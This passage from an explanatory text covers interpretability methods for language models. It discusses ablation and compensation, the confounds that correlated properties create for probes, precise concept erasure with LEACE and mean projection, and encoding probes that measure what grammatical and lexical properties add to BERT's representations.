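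Compensation differs from the redundancy Michel and colleagues found because the second layer changes what it does in response to the removal. A small rise in loss is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use a component. Researchers can measure the component's direct contribution to the output as well as the total effect of removing it. They can also hold later layers at their values from the intact model. If this increases the damage, the later layers had been compensating.

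Correlated properties cause a different problem, because removing one may also remove another. In English, most named entities begin with a capital letter, so a probe for entities may partly learn to detect capitalisation. If researchers project out the probe's direction and the model then predicts words less well, they can't tell whether the model was using information about entities or about capitalisation.

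Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to use features other than the intended concept, even when the concept's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Removing what the probe uses can then leave part of the concept in place and, in the worst case, destroy everything the model needs for its task.

One remedy is to train the probe on data in which the properties vary independently, such as text with names in lower case and ordinary words in capitals. Another is to test whether probes can still recover, after the erasure, the properties it was meant to leave intact. Removing whole heads makes the problem worse, because a head that helps with named entities probably moves other information too.

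### More precise erasure

Iterative nullspace projection often removes far more directions than necessary. If all the classes of words have the same average vector, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, even if the classes differ in other ways. Belrose and colleagues (2023) used this fact to build an erasure method called LEACE, which calculates the smallest change to the vectors that makes the averages equal.

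Suppose nouns have an average vector of (2, 1) and verbs of (0, 1). The averages differ only in the first number, so erasing that one direction makes them equal. With 45 tags, the averages differ along at most 44 directions, but repeated projection can remove hundreds. A simpler method, mean projection, removes the direction that connects two class averages.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that both methods remove the target information more precisely than iterative nullspace projection, which also makes random changes to the representation. The random-direction control in the original experiments can estimate the average damage from such changes, but it can't undo them. A drop in performance after a more precise erasure is therefore better evidence that the model used the property. LEACE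 still erases only what a linear classifier can read, and it can't separate two properties that always occur together.

### Predicting the representation from the property

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to correlated properties. It uses an *encoding probe*, which predicts a representation from a list of properties, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a property from a representation.

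Their first reason is that accuracies on different properties aren't on a common scale. For example, an ordinary probe on one speech model identified the speaker 94.5% of the time and the speech sound 70.3% of the time, but this doesn't mean that speaker identity shapes the representation more. Their second reason is that a probe may predict a word's grammatical category just by recognising the word.

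The encoding probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Shen and colleagues score it by the share of variation in the model's vectors that it fails to predict,

unexplained variance = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²,

where SS_res is the sum of the squared prediction errors and SS_tot is the total squared variation around the mean. They fit the regression once with all the properties and then again without one of them. The increase in unexplained variance is what that property adds to the rest.

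In a made-up example, the full regression leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 55% without word meanings and 43% without grammar. Word meanings then contribute 15 percentage points beyond the other properties and grammar contributes 3, and the two can be compared directly. If the figure had stayed at 40% without grammar, the grammatical labels would have added nothing, even if an ordinary probe could predict them very accurately. Conditional probing also controls for word identity, but it doesn't put several properties on one scale.

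Shen and colleagues analysed BERT using about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. They represented words by fastText vectors and grammar by automatically assigned labels and measurements, including part of speech, dependency relation and depth in the sentence tree. They report that grammar and words contribute independently to the representations in both speech and text models. This is some evidence against the idea that probes find grammar only because they recognise words.

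Their grammatical features also include a word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT adds a position vector to every token before its first layer, so position could account for part of what the regression attributes to grammar. Leaving out these two features separately would show how large that part is.

Shen and colleagues call their method observational and say it can't establish what role a property plays in the model's computations. A property may account for a lot of the variance in BERT's vectors without affecting the model's predictions, and one that accounts for very little may still affect whether BERT predicts "is" or "are".
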